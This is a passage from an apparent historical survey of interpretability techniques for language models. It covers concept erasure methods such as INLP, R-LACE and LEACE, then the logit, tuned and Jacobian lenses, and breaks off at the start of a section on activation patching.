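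Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used linear probes instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Remove every vector's component along the probe's weights w, replacing x with x − (w · x / w · w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

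If w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w · x = 10 and w · w = 25, so x becomes (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum for this new vector is 3×0.8 − 4×0.6 = 0, so the vector is now in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which that sum is zero. Every other vector also ends up with a sum of zero, so the probe can no longer separate them. One round is rarely enough because other directions may also partly predict the concept.

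On word vectors, a linear classifier could at first separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, accuracy was 49.3 percent, no better than guessing. Removing ten learned directions cut accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten hand-picked ones, the differences between gendered word pairs, cut it only to 80.7 percent.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tried INLP on about 393,000 short biographies, using a classifier to predict each person's profession from the activations of BERT, a Google language model that predicts missing words in a text. INLP roughly halved a measure of the gap between how often the classifier identified men's and women's professions correctly, from 0.184 to 0.095, but it also reduced overall accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

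Even from the word vectors, a small non-linear network could still recover gender with 85 percent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because they had only tried to stop linear classifiers from doing so.

### R-LACE and spectral removal

INLP removes more than it needs to. Each round deletes the direction most useful to the current probe, but this is usually not the direction whose removal would most reduce the accuracy of all later probes. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the problem as a game. One player deletes a fixed number of directions, and the other fits the best linear classifier to what remains. The first player tries to make that classifier as inaccurate as possible.

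If the second player uses linear regression, the game's exact solution is to delete the direction given by the covariance between the vectors and the label. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" gives no such formula for classification, so its method, R-LACE, searches for a good deletion by adjusting both players in turn.

R-LACE removed a single direction from BERT's activations for the biographies, which reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3 to 52.5 percent, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting professions only fell from 79.1 to 78.9 percent. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to hide gender equally well, and accuracy on professions fell to 71.9 percent. Adversarial training did worst. The adversary did little better than guessing by the end of training, but a new classifier recovered gender more than 99 percent of the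 time.

They also applied R-LACE to the pixels of face photographs. To erase the concept "glasses", the method drew something like sunglasses on every face. This is a legitimate solution, because a classifier can't tell who wears glasses if everyone seems to. Erasing a concept only requires making examples with and without it indistinguishable, so the concept can still appear in all of them.

At about the same time, *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal, a method that needs no probes. It computes the covariance between the vectors and the label, uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the directions in which the two vary together most, and deletes those directions. On word vectors, deleting two directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 to 50.2 percent. A second version targets certain non-linear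 patterns.

### Amnesic probing: erasure as an experiment

All of this work aimed to stop a system from using information it should not use. In June 2020, two months after INLP appeared, several of its inventors proposed using erasure instead to find out whether a model uses a property that a probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erases the property and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

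"Amnesic Probing" (2021) ran text through BERT, used INLP to erase one grammatical property from the final layer's activations, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94 percent before the erasure. Deleting many directions might lower accuracy whatever those directions encode, so the paper also tested deleting the same number of random directions.

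| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
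| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show that BERT did slightly better without information about where phrases begin and end, even though a probe could easily detect it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. Part of speech clearly mattered. When Elazar and colleagues gave the 12-type labels back to the model and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that losing those labels had caused the drop.

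The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence. Deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly everything, and deleting the same number at random did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model, but six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

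Amnesic probing made erasure a tool for interpretability. An experimenter who wants to know what one concept does should change nothing else, but INLP was too crude for that.

### LEACE: the theorem and the smallest edit

A concept is guarded if no classifier of a given type can use the activations to predict it better than by always making the same guess. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defined this idea formally. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues used it to work out exactly when a concept is guarded against linear classifiers, and then found the smallest edit to the activations that guards it.

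The theorem is that activations guard a concept against linear classifiers exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept's label. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. For a yes-or-no concept, zero covariance means the average activation is the same for the "yes" and "no" examples.

If the two groups have the same average activation, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess. Its average output over each group equals its output for that group's average activation, so both groups have the same average output. The error measures used to fit classifiers are usually convex, which means that a group's average error is at least as large as the error from giving every example the group's average output. Equal averages are also necessary, because if they differ, a classifier can reduce its error by giving a small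 weight to the direction of the difference.

The theorem covers convex measures of error, not raw accuracy. Suppose 90 percent of the "yes" examples lie at 1 and the rest at −9, while 90 percent of the "no" examples lie at −1 and the rest at 9. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression will make the same guess for every example. Yet a cut-off at zero, which ordinary training would not find, would classify 90 percent of the examples correctly.

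Many edits make the covariance zero, including replacing every activation with the same vector. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit with the smallest average squared change among those that multiply activations by a matrix and add a constant. The answer is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and the matrix W "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that covaries with the label, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only averages and covariances, so it doesn't require training a probe.

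For a single yes-or-no concept the formula becomes simpler. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and c the vector of their covariances with the label. Then

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ and x₂, both with mean zero. Their variances are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. The label z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and its covariances with the two entries are c = (0.5, 0). These numbers arise, for example, if x₂ is +1 or −1 at random and x₁ is the sum of x₂ and a copy of the label that is right three times out of four.

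The inverse of Σ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). This gives cᵀ Σ⁻¹ x = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c = 0.25, so LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0) and the edited activation is (x₂, x₂). The edit removes the unreliable copy of the label from x₁ and keeps the rest of x₁.

No smaller edit of this kind would work. Any weighted sum a x₁ + b x₂ has covariance 0.5a with the label, so a must be zero and the new first entry has to be some multiple k of x₂. The average squared change is then

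E[(x₁ − k x₂)²] = 2 − 2k + k²

which is smallest at k = 1, where it equals 1. The second entry already has zero covariance with the label, so it can stay as it is. Simply deleting x₁ means choosing k = 0, which costs 2. INLP would do even worse here. Its first probe would rely on x₁ − x₂, and deleting that direction leaves (x₁ + x₂)/2 in both entries, which still covaries with the label. A second round would then delete everything that remained, at a total cost of 3.

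Earlier methods only deleted directions. LEACE can also use the remaining entries to reconstruct part of what it removes. One disadvantage is that, unlike deletion, this can make activations longer. Belrose and colleagues found that activations grew out of control at certain layers of some models, and they had to blend LEACE with spectral removal to prevent this.

### What LEACE found in language models

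On BERT's activations for the biographies, LEACE was the only method that reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting gender to chance while changing the activations only slightly, and it was about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. Hiding gender from linear classifiers did not guarantee that they would perform equally well for men and women.

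They also repeated the amnesic probing experiment for part of speech, this time erasing it from one BERT layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions without fully hiding part of speech, while LEACE removed only 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP had probably destroyed other information that BERT needed, which would have led an experimenter to the wrong layer.

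Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer of a model, a procedure they called concept scrubbing. Editing one layer alters the activations in all later layers, so they worked in order, fitting and applying the edit at the first layer before computing the activations for the second. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA models and from Pythia, a model family from the research group EleutherAI. The table shows how many bits each model needed per byte of text, where lower is better.

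| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | Spectral removal | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost nothing, so the models do seem to depend heavily on part of speech. Spectral removal erased the same concept as LEACE but did much more damage, so anyone who had used it alone would have overestimated how much part of speech matters. Even the LEACE result may be an overestimate. After scrubbing, both Pythia models in the table did worse than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. It is hard to see why losing part of speech alone would do that. Belrose and colleagues say researchers still need to test scrubbing on much narrower concepts.

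### Non-linear classifiers and later work

Linear erasure can leave a concept recoverable by non-linear classifiers. After R-LACE was applied to word vectors, such classifiers could still recover gender more than 90 percent of the time, and LEACE offers no protection against them either. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tried to extend INLP by replacing its linear probes with neural networks and following their gradients. But Belrose and colleagues report that erasers fitted against one kind of non-linear classifier tend to fail against others. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier without ruining the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations might contain the concept in encrypted form.

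Erasing a concept more precisely can make it easier for neural networks to extract. In a blog post, EleutherAI described a version of LEACE for cases where the label of every example is known. If the two classes are equally common, it moves each activation towards the other class by half the difference between the class means, so that both means end up at the midpoint. This is the smallest edit that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept. But because the edit depends on the label, the edited activations still contain information about it. In early experiments, neural networks trained on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

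*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove the influence of confounding attributes from document embeddings. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used it to erase language models' distinction between political and non-political content. *MidSteer* (2026) proved that deleting a concept with a steering vector is the special case of LEACE in which the activations are already centred and whitened.

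Other recent work has found limits to what erasure can mean. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain models' decisions, tested LEACE only on a dataset about diseases, where a symptom can be absent. It did not use LEACE for gender or occupation, because a person without a given occupation usually has another. The sunglasses drawn by R-LACE show the same problem.

Concepts can also overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two concepts whose directions have a dot product of ρ. If ρ = 0.8, deleting the second direction shortens a vector along the first to 60 percent of its length. An edit can remove the second concept and preserve the first exactly, but it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 1.67 when ρ = 0.8. This factor grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

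A concept hidden across a whole dataset may also remain detectable within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender, for example, might be hidden across a set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) addresses this by requiring erasure within each category of the main task. It also notes that LEACE's guarantee covers the examples used to fit it and does not automatically extend to new ones. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) places LEACE in a common framework with SPLINCE, a newer method that erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task.

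### Where erasure came from

In July 2016, more than three years before the first Circuits article, Bolukbasi and colleagues erased a concept by subtracting a direction. INLP appeared in April 2020, only a month after that article. The INLP paper describes the method as a combination of the 2016 approach and adversarial training, and notes that it resembles partial least squares, an established regression method.

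None of the derivations uses a finding about circuits. INLP requires labelled vectors and linear probes, and spectral removal requires a covariance matrix. The LEACE proof relies on averages, convexity and least squares, and would apply equally well to data that did not come from a neural network.

There is also plenty of evidence that these methods were invented independently. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that Schmidt had separately noticed the bias in word vectors and proposed deleting gender dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues describe Shao and colleagues' work as concurrent with R-LACE. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed deleting the difference between the two class averages, and Belrose and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to spectral removal for a yes-or-no concept. These last two methods were not fully independent, because both teams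 were trying to improve on INLP, but their common source was research on fairness, not circuits.

Most of the people who developed these methods worked in university language research. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University in Israel co-wrote *Lipstick on a Pig* and the papers on INLP, amnesic probing and R-LACE. The European Research Council funded INLP and R-LACE. The researchers were motivated by fairness and, in the case of amnesic probing, by dissatisfaction with what probes could show.

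LEACE has the closest connection to the reverse-engineering program. Its first author, Nora Belrose, worked at EleutherAI, which also contributed to the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues justify using a linear method on deep networks by arguing that networks store features in linear subspaces. As evidence, they cite Elhage and colleagues' work on transformer circuits and a post by Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that work. This gave them a reason to try concept scrubbing, so the program may have influenced how they used LEACE. But they took from it the idea that concepts are directions, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had already relied on in 2016.

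The program probably did not speed up the discovery of the LEACE formula much either. Two of LEACE's six authors, Shauli Ravfogel and Ryan Cotterell, had worked on R-LACE, which already contained the covariance solution for regression, and other teams had reached edits that satisfied the theorem without being able to prove it. LEACE added a proof that equal averages are necessary and sufficient, and found the smallest edit that achieves them. Fairness researchers had good reason to want both the proof and the smallest edit.

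## The logit lens, 2020 to 2026: reading a model's guesses layer by layer

Probes and erasure both start from a concept that a researcher has chosen and labelled. The logit lens needs no labels or training because it reuses the language model's output matrix, which is already a classifier. In August 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist showed in the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT* that this matrix also gives sensible results on activations from the middle of the network.

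The earlier example with "Paris" and "Rome" shows the method. The final vector there was (2, 1), the output matrix had the columns (3, 0) and (1, 2), and "Paris" beat "Rome" by 6 to 4. Suppose the vector one layer earlier was (1, 2), so the last layer added (1, −1). Multiplying (1, 2) by the same columns gives 3 for "Paris" and 5 for "Rome". If these were the only two tokens, "Paris" would have a probability of 12 percent before the last layer and 88 percent after it. By this reading, the model's top guess changed from "Rome" to "Paris" in the last layer.

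Real models also rescale the vector to a standard size before the multiplication, a step called layer normalisation. If h is the activation at some layer and W is the output matrix, then

model's scores = norm(h + outputs of all later layers) × W

lens scores = norm(h) × W

The lens therefore treats the later layers as if they added nothing.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The post used the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, activations of 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, its successor. In the earliest layers the top guesses were sometimes nonsense. After that they tended to be words of the right general type, and by the middle of the network GPT-2's final choice was usually near the top of the list.

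Even the wrong guesses were often reasonable. At the start of the word "autoregressive" in the abstract, GPT-2 first guessed "autoreceptor", then guessed correctly in later layers. After "model with 175", where the next word was "billion", the middle layers guessed "million" and the final layer guessed a comma.

The guesses almost never looked like the token the model had just read. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late ones the output. After a single layer, the activation already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. Two readers then suggested measuring the change from the input's side, and the jump was much smaller on that measure. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high among 50,000 tokens.

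Another test showed that the lens can miss information. The input included a statement that when people say "plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, and then repeated the phrase "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word reached the top of the lens's list only in the last layers. The model must have kept the word available in some form that the output matrix could not decode. According to the post, the lens extracts only some of the information in the activations.

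The trick would not work on every network. A network could make the same predictions as GPT-2 while each layer rotated the vector arbitrarily, and the output matrix would then produce gibberish at every layer except the last. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so by default the meaning of each direction carries over from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A single change of size 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four changes of size 1 add 4 in total.

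These reasons explain gradual change, but not why the input disappears so quickly. One commenter's plausible answer was that a token's vector is already a prediction of the next word from that token alone. That prediction is bound to be poor, and the first layer adds hundreds of words of context.

### An earlier lens for BERT

The post's author wrote that they had not seen the observation anywhere else. But Kao, Wu and colleagues at National Taiwan University had reported almost the same thing seven months earlier, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (January 2020). They applied BERT's output layer, without further training, to the activations of all the other layers. The operation differs only in that BERT's output layer is a small network with one hidden layer, while GPT-2's is a single matrix.

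For most of the models tested, the output layer recovered more than 80 percent of a sentence's input tokens from the intermediate layers, though BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, was an exception. A line from a film review about "a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" was still nearly intact at BERT's third layer. The contrast with GPT-2 probably comes from training. BERT learns to fill in words at their own positions using the whole sentence as context, whereas GPT-2 has to turn each token into the next one.

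Kao and colleagues had two motives, neither of which involved circuits. Hewitt and Liang had found that a trained probe can learn a task by itself, so Kao and colleagues wanted a decoder that needs no training. They also wanted to make models deeper, and reasoned that because neighbouring layers produce such similar activations, they could copy some layers without breaking the model. After further training, the deeper models gained about one point on a question-answering test.

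A reader of the LessWrong post eventually found this paper and commented that it "invents essentially the same technique". By then, people already used the post's name for the technique and credited the post with it. A course page by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), *Lenses*, calls the post the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model, which is accurate only because the claim is limited to GPT-like models.

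The post also presented the lens as a shift away from attention, which most other work on the insides of transformers had studied. This was a fair description of the general trend, though some language researchers had already objected to that trend. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken and Löser (2019) had argued that activations contain information as valuable as that in attention, and had used probes to follow the activations from layer to layer.

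### Shared embeddings and early exits

*Interpreting GPT* names only one precedent for its general picture, the Universal Transformer. This 2018 design applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can be understood as refining a guess. Other parts of the idea were just as old.

In 2016 Ofir Press and Lior Wolf recommended that language models use the same matrix to look up a token's vector at the start and to score tokens at the end, and OpenAI's first GPT did so. When a commenter doubted that GPT-2 did too, nostalgebraist pointed to the lines of OpenAI's code that reuse the matrix. The logit lens uses only the output side, so it doesn't need the sharing. But someone who thinks of the matrix as a dictionary between vectors and words, and knows that it works at the first layer and the last, will naturally wonder whether it also works at the layers between.

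Engineers had also been taking predictions from the middle of networks to save computation. BranchyNet, a 2016 design for image classifiers, had extra classifiers partway through so that the network could stop early on easy images. In 2019 Maha Elbayad and colleagues built a translation transformer with output classifiers after its layers. In both systems, the extra classifiers are trained along with the network. Alain and Bengio's probes, which predicted an image network's own categories from each layer, were classifiers added afterwards. The logit lens needs no added classifier because it applies the model's own output layer to the intermediate layers.

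### Reading feed-forward layers as vocabulary

In December 2020, four months after the post, Mor Geva, Roei Schuster, Jonathan Berant and Omer Levy used the same multiplication for a different purpose. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights, and few people had studied what they do. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva's team observed that the output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

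output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each v is a fixed vector stored in the weights, which they called a value. Each m is a number that depends on how well the current activation matches a second stored vector, the key. Because the layer adds its output to the running vector, we can multiply each value by the output matrix on its own to see which tokens it makes more likely.

In the toy example, the last layer added (1, −1). If this was one value with m = 1, the columns for "Paris" and "Rome" give it scores of 3 and −1. Adding these to the earlier scores of 3 and 5 gives 6 and 4, so the guess changes from "Rome" to "Paris". When the logit lens shows that a guess changed between two layers, reading the values can show what changed it.

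Geva's team found that in the upper layers of a 16-layer model, the tokens a value promoted had some tendency to match the words that came next in the texts that best activated its key. The lower layers showed hardly any match. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the work that followed. Dar and colleagues projected whole weight matrices onto the vocabulary, and others used the same projection to label steering vectors and the weights of probes.

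This is closer to reverse engineering than the logit lens is, because it assigns a role to particular components. Geva and her co-authors were language researchers, mostly at Tel Aviv University and the Allen Institute for AI, and they were asking what individual components do a year before Elhage and colleagues published their framework for transformers.

### The tuned lens

In May 2021, nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models and found that it worked badly on GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. Keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the ones before it partly fixed this. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found more failures. On a sample text, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for a GPT-Neo model before layer 21, even with the last layer kept. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and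 of OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, the top guess was often the input token.

The lens also favours some tokens over others. For GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. In most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion weights differed by only 0.0068 bits. A bias this large makes it hard to interpret the sequence of guesses as a model updating its predictions in response to evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict the direction of the next change.

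They traced the trouble to two causes. The later layers may add something that is not zero on average, so leaving them out shifts every vector by a constant amount. And the same information may lie along different directions at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning, for each layer, a matrix A and a vector b:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the model's own final prediction and the lens's prediction. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, with the model's weights fixed. It uses no human labels, so it does not push the lens to learn facts about the text that the model has not learned. The lens is also much smaller than a new classifier would be. For the largest GPT-2 model, A has about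 2.6 million entries (1,600 × 1,600), while a new output matrix for the layer would have 80 million.

The tuned lens predicted the models' final outputs better than the logit lens, and with much less bias, on every family of models Belrose and colleagues tried. A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model derived from it, with predictions that were worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. The researchers then tested whether the directions that most affect the lens's predictions also affect the model's. When they removed those directions from the activations, the model's output tended to change disproportionately.

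However, a lens can predict the output well without revealing what the model is doing at that layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on an Anthropic model and found that in roughly the first third of the network, the matrix A did almost nothing. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in those layers came from b, which is the same for every input, so the lens had mostly learned which tokens are common.

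### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published a third lens, announced in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It was meant to find words that the model is in a position to say, whether or not it is about to say them.

The lens relies on the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues take the activation at one layer and token position, and compute how small changes to it would affect the final activation, both at that position and at all later ones. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts. The result is a single matrix J for each layer, and

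Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

where softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. (This equation writes the output matrix on the left, but the multiplication is the same.) Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives back the logit lens.

In the toy example, the logit lens reads the vector (1, 2) as "Rome". Suppose that in one text, a small increase in the second entry raises the final vector's first entry by 0.8 times that amount and its second by 0.2 times. In another text the figures are 0.4 and 0.6, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that increasing the first entry raises only the final vector's first entry, by the same amount. Then J turns (1, 2) into (1 + 0.6×2, 0.4×2) = (2.2, 0.8), which scores 6.6 for "Paris" and 3.8 for "Rome". The top word changes because J accounts for later layers converting much of the second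 entry into the first, which the logit lens ignores.

The averaging is there to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what one particular text does with it. In one comparison, the model had to work out that a description referred to Mars before it could answer "red":

| Lens | Map applied before the output matrix | Reading on the Mars prompt (depth from 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
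| Logit lens | None | "Mars" and then "red" in upper layers, fragments below 58 |
| Tuned lens | A h + b, trained to match the final output | "red" from 38 onwards |
| Jacobian lens | J h, averaged over texts | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens skipped the intermediate step because it was trained to give the answer as early as possible. Across six kinds of test with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than the tuned lens or the logit lens, although it beat the logit lens only modestly on two of the six. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but Gurnee and colleagues count this in its favour because they did not want a lens that predicts the output ahead of time.

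The researchers supported the readings with interventions. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. Replacing the "Soccer" part of the activations with an equal amount of "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". On prompts like the one about Mars, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions. But the lens works only for concepts that have a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

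*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which the company commissioned from an outside researcher, explains why the Jacobian works better than a map trained to predict the final layer. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" long before it has computed whether the text will mention sport. A trained map learns whatever tends to accompany such an activation at the final layer, including conclusions that later layers have yet to draw. The Jacobian measures what the model would be more likely to say if the activation contained slightly more "basketball", a change too small to make later layers draw new conclusions. It also helps to count effects on later tokens, because "basketball" is rarely the next word. Versions limited to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests.

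The reviewer and two students also reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, with only 25 texts. But the LessWrong post *J-Lens* (2026) reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the new lens lost to the logit lens at every layer of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. At the first layer of the small model, it ranked the correct answer 11,184th. Gurnee and colleagues would expect some of this from a lens that predicts the next token poorly, but it also lost on a test that it should win according to the theory behind it. The small model may have little unspoken reasoning to find, in which case the lens's good results are due to the use of large models as much as to the method.

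### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Two improvements followed within months. The post *R-Lens* (2026) is based on the suspicion that errors build up as the calculation of J works backwards from the last layer, so J would be least accurate for the early layers. To reduce these errors, it treats certain quantities as constants during the calculation, such as the amount by which layer normalisation rescales a vector. The rules for doing this come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs.

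The effect on early layers can be large. At the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens showed "against" at layer 4, and the Jacobian lens never showed it. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage generally grew with model size. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something their lens could not read. The R-lens results show that at least part of the noise in the early-layer readings came from their lens.

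Ayonrinde and Lindsey described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. Averaging Jacobians equally across all token positions includes some that are very noisy. The J++ lens instead sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor.

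### What the lenses owe to circuits research

Kao and colleagues applied essentially the same operation as the logit lens to BERT two months before the first Circuits article. Nostalgebraist's GPT version came five months after that article and sixteen months before the program published its framework for transformers. Building the lens required knowledge of the transformer's design, but no findings about circuits. The two versions also seem independent, since nostalgebraist didn't know about the BERT paper and used the lens to study a different question.

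The post shows little apparent trace of the program. It presents the lens as an observation from nostalgebraist's own work with GPT-2 and does not mention circuits. A commenter did recommend a matrix decomposition that OpenAI's Clarity team, the group behind *Zoom In*, liked to use. The wider community deserves more credit. The post found its readers through LessWrong, two of those readers corrected its analysis, and researchers who gathered there later made the lens a standard tool. Circuit researchers also use the same multiplication to measure how much a single component adds to a token's score.

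The tuned lens has more varied sources. Belrose and colleagues worked at EleutherAI, the safety organisation FAR AI and three universities. They describe their method as a form of early exit and a relative of model stitching, a 2015 technique for joining the bottom half of one network to the top half of another. They also report that Din and colleagues proposed a fairly similar method at the same time, so the improvement did not depend on a single team. The program did influence how they tested the lens. They cite *Zoom In* for the principle that an interpretation should predict the effect of intervening on the network. But the procedure they built on that principle borrows from principal component analysis, and they present amnesic probing as an existing alternative.

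The Jacobian lens drew much more on the reverse-engineering program. Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey conceived it at Anthropic, on a team whose leaders include Olah, and published it in the same online series as Elhage and colleagues' framework. Gurnee and colleagues trace the use of linear approximations in transformer interpretability to that framework, in which Elhage and colleagues pointed out that attention layers become linear if you hold fixed which tokens they attend to. The R-lens similarly drew on the program, since its rules come from a method for approximating activation patching.

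But the mathematics has a longer history outside the program. In 2017 TCAV used gradients to measure how a direction affects an image classifier's output. In 2019 Mohan and colleagues showed that certain image-denoising networks act on any given picture as an exact linear map, and *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) extended the idea to language models, one input at a time. The method most similar to the Jacobian lens came in 2023 from Evan Hernandez and colleagues, who averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples to get a map for a single relation, such as the one from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Replacing the relation with the model's whole output gives a method very close to the Jacobian lens.

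Nobody seems to have taken that step in the three years after Hernandez's paper, though the ingredients were public. One reason may be that anyone who judged lenses by how well they predict the output, which is what the tuned lens is trained to do, would have rejected the Jacobian lens as the worst available. It is useful only to someone who wants to see the steps between question and answer. Reverse engineers want to see those steps, and the program probably deserves credit for the lens arriving when it did. But others want to see them too, and the lens doesn't show how a model gets from one step to the next. The review of the Anthropic paper distinguishes methods that find the variables in a computation from methods that find the algorithm, and puts the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group.

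## Activation patching and circuit discovery, 2020 to 2025: the tools closest to reverse engineering

A lens shows which words an activation favours, but not whether the model later uses that information. Activation patching tests this directly by replacing one activation while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. Most methods for finding circuits repeat this operation many times, but researchers introduced it to language models while studying gender bias, not reverse engineering.

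### Two prompts, three runs

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates patching with two prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experiment works as follows:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
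3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Let the later layers continue as usual.

If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers used it. A common measure is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −3 on the Colosseum prompt and 1.9 on the patched run. Then

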